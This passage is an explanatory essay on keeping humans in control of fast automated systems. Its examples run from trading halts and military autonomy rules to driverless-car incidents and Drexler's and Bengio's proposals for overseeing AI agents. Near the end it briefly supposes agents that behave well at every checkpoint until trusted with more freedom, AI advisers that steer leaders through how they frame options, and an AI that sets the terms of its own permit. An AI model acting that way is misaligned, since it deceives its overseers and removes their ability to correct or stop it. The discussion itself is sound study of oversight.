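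A limit works less well if people can click past it, because it then becomes a request for approval, and people stop reading those. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in small pieces. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and prices had briefly dropped across Europe. British regulators found that Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the whole order. A warning had appeared, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read it all.

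A limit also restricts only what it measures. A cap on the size of each order does not stop a program from sending a thousand small ones, and a spending limit does not stop an AI agent from emailing a confidential file to the wrong person, because sending an email costs nothing.

### Defence against sudden attacks

A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second might come into a ship's view 25 kilometres away, a little over 80 seconds before it hits. If ten arrive together, the crew has eight seconds for each. Many warships therefore carry guns that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles on their own once the crew has switched on automatic mode.

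The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Instead, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them.

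Some defensive weapons can skip this senior review and go through the usual procurement process. For example, a weapon may qualify if operators supervise it and it defends a base or a crewed ship against objects such as missiles, rather than people. The attack must be one that leaves very little time to respond or is meant to overwhelm the defences with numbers. Case-by-case approval fails when deadlines are short or there are too many decisions, and the exemption covers both situations.

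The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. Operators must be able to see what it is doing and have a clear way to switch it off. If an approved weapon's software, targets, surroundings or missions change substantially, senior officials must review it again.

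These rules date from January 2023, the latest update given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and may have changed since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the hurry and wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if the new version cut testing short or made it harder for commanders to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026).

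People disagree about how much judgement is "appropriate". An article in War on the Rocks argues that people exercise it when they authorise force before deploying a weapon, and that talk of a human "in the loop" wrongly suggests constant oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. A cruise missile, for example, can fly for an hour without anyone approving the final strike, but someone has chosen its target. A person who deploys a weapon that selects its own targets approves a whole category of them, and so has to be right about everything that might fall into it.

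Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal to define the term more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and records would have to show how it selected its targets.

The category can be wrong even when a person decides to fire. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the criteria for this category were very broad. The jet's identification signal had probably failed too. The soldiers had very little time and saw a target that met the criteria, so their approval did almost nothing beyond applying the rule.

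The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber weapons, although they may leave people even less time.

### Slowing the process

People can also slow a process down until they can keep up with it. US exchanges usually stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close until the next day. These rules stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Fifteen minutes is enough time to read the news, call a client or switch off a program, unlike the five-second pause during the 2010 crash.

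A badly designed trading halt can make a fall in prices worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5% and closed the market for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. After the 15-minute halt, investors hurried to sell before a closure could stop them. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four days in force.

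Sandberg objected more generally that automatic halts stop only the kinds of events that someone described beforehand. They may let anything else through while giving people a false sense of security. An ideal trigger would go off whenever the market was in serious trouble and at no other time. Price and trading volume are sensible measures, but Sandberg pointed out that they can miss a change in how prices move together, which may be an early sign of a wider crisis.

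For example, suppose a fund owns equal amounts of 100 shares, each of which typically moves 2% a day. If the shares move independently, their gains and losses mostly cancel out, and the fund typically moves 0.2%. If they all start moving together, the fund moves 2%, ten times as much. Each share's move is still normal, so a trading halt based on the moves of individual shares would not be triggered.

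Halts can also happen too often. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. This made it harder to tell what funds holding those shares were worth, and some funds sold for much less than the value of the shares they held.

Other market rules slow trading continuously. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay gives IEX time to update certain investors' orders before faster traders take advantage of an old price.

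The economist Eric Budish and his colleagues proposed in 2015 that exchanges should replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second. In an auction, orders that arrive in time compete on price, so being faster helps only if the news comes just before the auction closes. If one trader is faster by δ and there is an auction every τ, the chance of this is

δ/τ

With ten auctions a second, a one-millisecond lead is 1% of the time between auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used periodic auctions until 2020, and by the end it held one every five seconds.

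A person can't properly approve an order in a tenth of a second or in five seconds. But these rules reduce what a firm gains by being slightly faster, which weakens its reason for dropping human approval. An hourly auction would leave enough time for approval, but investors would have to wait up to an hour to trade, and prices would be out of date for much of the day.

A speed limit also has to apply to everyone whose speed matters. In 2010, when one exchange slowed trading in Accenture shares, orders went to other exchanges. An exchange can impose a limit on its members, and a government can impose one on its exchanges, but a country cannot impose one on an enemy's missiles.

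### Safe holding actions

Sometimes a machine can do something safe while it waits for people. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons spacecraft was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, stopped its scientific work and signalled to Earth. The signal took about four and a half hours to arrive, and the engineers took three days to restore normal operations. They lost some observations but nothing essential, because a spacecraft can coast through empty space for days without instructions.

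Stopping to ask for help during the flyby would have ruined the mission, because New Horizons would have been far past Pluto by the time an answer came. The engineers had therefore set the spacecraft to handle faults itself and continue its observations during those few days.

A holding action is useful if it makes the loss from waiting grow more slowly. In the earlier worked example, slowing that growth from 0.2 to 0.05 a minute raises the net gain of asking from 0.68 to 4.05, so the holding action is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 3.37.

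A response also has to be ready in advance. Sandberg noted that when events move too fast for careful thought, people may still have time to start actions they have already planned. Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and can't stop it. Wiener wrote that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the right spell. Knight's technicians were in much the same position while they looked for the fault in their software.

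The planned action can be wrong for the situation. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is usually safer than blocking the road, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

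An action that is safe for one machine can also cause trouble if many take it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but as a precaution they sometimes sent a request for a person at the company to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars sent far more requests at once than the company had planned for, so a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

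### Goals and plans

People can also approve a goal and leave a machine to carry it out, as the pilot of the X-29 chose where to fly while the computers moved the controls. Wiener warned that people who use a fast machine need to give it the right purpose. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country. Commanders could study the rules for years and still miss the omission.

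Approving a detailed plan avoids some of this danger, because people can see how the machine would reach the goal. But a plan can take away choices that people later want. On 1 August 1914, after a misleading report that Britain would keep France out of the war, the German Kaiser told his generals to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The army had a detailed timetable for attacking France first, and had stopped updating its plan for the east the year before. The Kaiser had the authority to change the plan, but the army had no other plan ready.

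### Does oversight have to slow AI research?

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could fully automate AI research and still keep it under human oversight without slowing it down. He distinguished between participation, guidance and monitoring. A researcher who has to approve each experiment is participating, and the research waits for the answer. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, for example by testing how well a new component works in practice. Monitoring means watching for signs of danger in areas such as information flows, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that people can step in if needed. The research can continue during both guidance and monitoring.

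Drexler also separated basic research from applications. AI systems can improve algorithms and training methods without acting directly on the world. The risks come mainly from applications, which developers build afterwards. He argued that human involvement is often part of building applications, since a designer has to find out what people want. He did not claim that people could oversee every application without delay.

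People can guide research without stopping it, but they then see only some of the steps. The illustration below assumes that each research cycle improves an AI system by 1%, and compares a one-day approval after every cycle with a weekly review that does not interrupt the work.

| Research cycles a day | Slowdown from approving every cycle | Cycles between weekly reviews | Improvement between reviews |
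|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 7 | 7% |
| 10 | 11 times | 70 | 2 times |
| 100 | 101 times | 700 | About 1,060 times |

A weekly review works well when the research runs one cycle a day. At 100 cycles a day, it still causes no delay, but the reviewers approve objectives for one system and a week later find a system that is a thousand times better. They could keep up by making the research pause after every doubling, but then they would be participating in it again. Drexler's proposal keeps its speed by replacing approval with monitoring, so the work continues even if the monitors are asleep or don't understand what they see.

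Research is also not fully separate from the outside world. An AI agent doing research can run programs on its developer's computers, where a mistake or a deliberate attack could do harm before anyone builds an application.

Drexler expected competition to favour AI control of fast decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thought people would keep strategic decisions, which are less urgent, have higher stakes and often involve unclear goals. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. In an emergency, a leader could pick from a short list by instinct. People can also take their time over a strategy that includes fast responses. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for immediate retaliation. Leaders who handed over ever more important decisions would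 take bigger risks for smaller benefits, so Drexler expected them to keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

*Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, written in 2017 about an earlier version, was "fairly sceptical" that this would happen. One reason for doubt is that a leader who accepts the AI's first suggestion 99 times out of 100 may come to see asking as pointless, especially if a rival has stopped asking. But a day's delay does much less harm to a ten-year strategy than to a share trade, so competition puts less pressure on strategic approval.

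A more serious problem is that leaders may keep their authority only in name. Drexler himself warned that competition could favour AI advisers that give appealing advice over those that give good advice. A leader could then make every decision personally, but choose from options that an AI had selected and described to get a particular answer.

### Intervention points for AI agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government institutes. In a companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that people cannot approve every action an agent takes as tasks become longer and more complicated. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between these points, people can monitor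 agents, review their actions in batches and use other AI systems to help.

According to the companion report, Singapore's government tells organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked users to confirm actions with real consequences. It required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

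Bengio and colleagues also recommend letting agents do more without approval once they have proved reliable. This is sensible, but an agent's record is evidence mainly about the kind of work it has done. A company that finds no mistakes in a large sample of routine payments has good reason to stop requiring approval for small invoices, but it has learned little about how the agent would handle a large invoice from a new supplier.

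The agent may also change after people approve it, as its memory fills up, its tools get updated or attackers feed it false information. Bengio and colleagues therefore want monitoring that is independent of the agent's own reports. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that people should extend an agent's authority only when they have evidence that its powers have clear limits, that someone will detect its failures and that it can recover safely. The evidence must cover the whole system, including the software and permissions around the model, because the same model can behave very differently with other tools.

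People should also be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions at any time, using controls that it cannot alter. One set of graduated responses in the companion report starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. The milder steps can limit harm while people find out what is wrong, which is useful because someone who isn't sure may hesitate to shut down a system that a whole company relies on.

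These recommendations cover agents that malfunction, that an attacker controls or that people misuse. Bengio and colleagues state that the recommendations do not cover agents that work exactly as designed but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Wiener worried about this kind of agent. It might behave well at every intervention point until people trusted it with enough freedom to do something else.

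### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should ever hand over to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

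*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that governs society is different from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction does not depend on speed or on how much harm a mistake can do. A driverless car makes life-and-death decisions faster than anyone could approve them. But the passenger chooses the destination, and public authorities set the traffic rules and can take the cars off the road. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident in San Francisco. An AI that governed society could set the conditions for its own permit, so perhaps nobody else would have the power to suspend it.

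Many uses of AI lie between these two. An AI that decides who gets a loan completes a separate task for each applicant. But if every bank uses the same AI, it effectively decides who can buy a house, even though nobody chose to let an AI govern housing. Whether people have kept control then depends on whether a bank, court or parliament can still change the AI's rules, and whether the banks could lend without it.

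### When does standing approval count as control?

A person who approved a machine's rules years ago controls it today only if someone can still withdraw that approval, and it matters who can. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reported that the memorandum of June 2026 also bars companies from disabling AI models that the US military has deployed. An army has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off its equipment during a battle. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, and would then have to persuade the military to act.

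The people who can withdraw approval can sometimes also drop the requirement for it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some US weapons can act fully autonomously and that only policy restricts them to semi-autonomous use. A policy change could let these weapons attack without a person selecting the targets, without any modification to the weapons.

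The speed of withdrawal matters as well. The harm a machine can do before people stop it is roughly

harm per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and stop it

A limit can reduce the harm from a slow response. If an agent can spend no more than $1,000 a day and its owner takes a week to notice a problem, it can spend at most $7,000 by mistake. Without the limit, it might spend that much in a second. A stop button is not enough, because a person won't press it until they notice the problem. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the mere existence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

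An approval gives more protection if it expires. Suppose an agent's permission to pay invoices lapses every evening unless an employee renews it. If she falls ill, the agent can make at most one more day's payments. With approval, unlike monitoring, nothing happens if the person does nothing, and expiry restores much of that advantage. Trains have used the same idea for over a century, with brakes that come on if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. But the employee can get used to renewing the permission without checking anything, just as she can with individual requests.

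The hardest cases are those that nobody foresaw. The Defense Department's rule that a weapon must stop or ask when it cannot stay within its limits is a good one, but it works only if the weapon can detect when that happens. The Patriot battery and Cruise's car both treated an unusual situation as a familiar one, so nothing prompted either to ask. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, and one in a thousand falls outside what people had in mind when they approved its rules. If it recognises 90% of these, it will ask people about 900 of them and go ahead with the other 100 without asking.

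A list of what an agent may do handles surprises better than a list of what it may not do. If an agent may pay only approved suppliers, a payment to anyone new has to wait for a person, whereas the same payment would go through if the agent were only barred from paying a list of suspicious accounts. But an approved list leads to more requests, and it is practical only if the machine's job is narrow enough for people to list what it needs to do. That is easy for an airbag, which can only inflate, but much harder for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs, because permission to run programs covers almost anything a computer can do.
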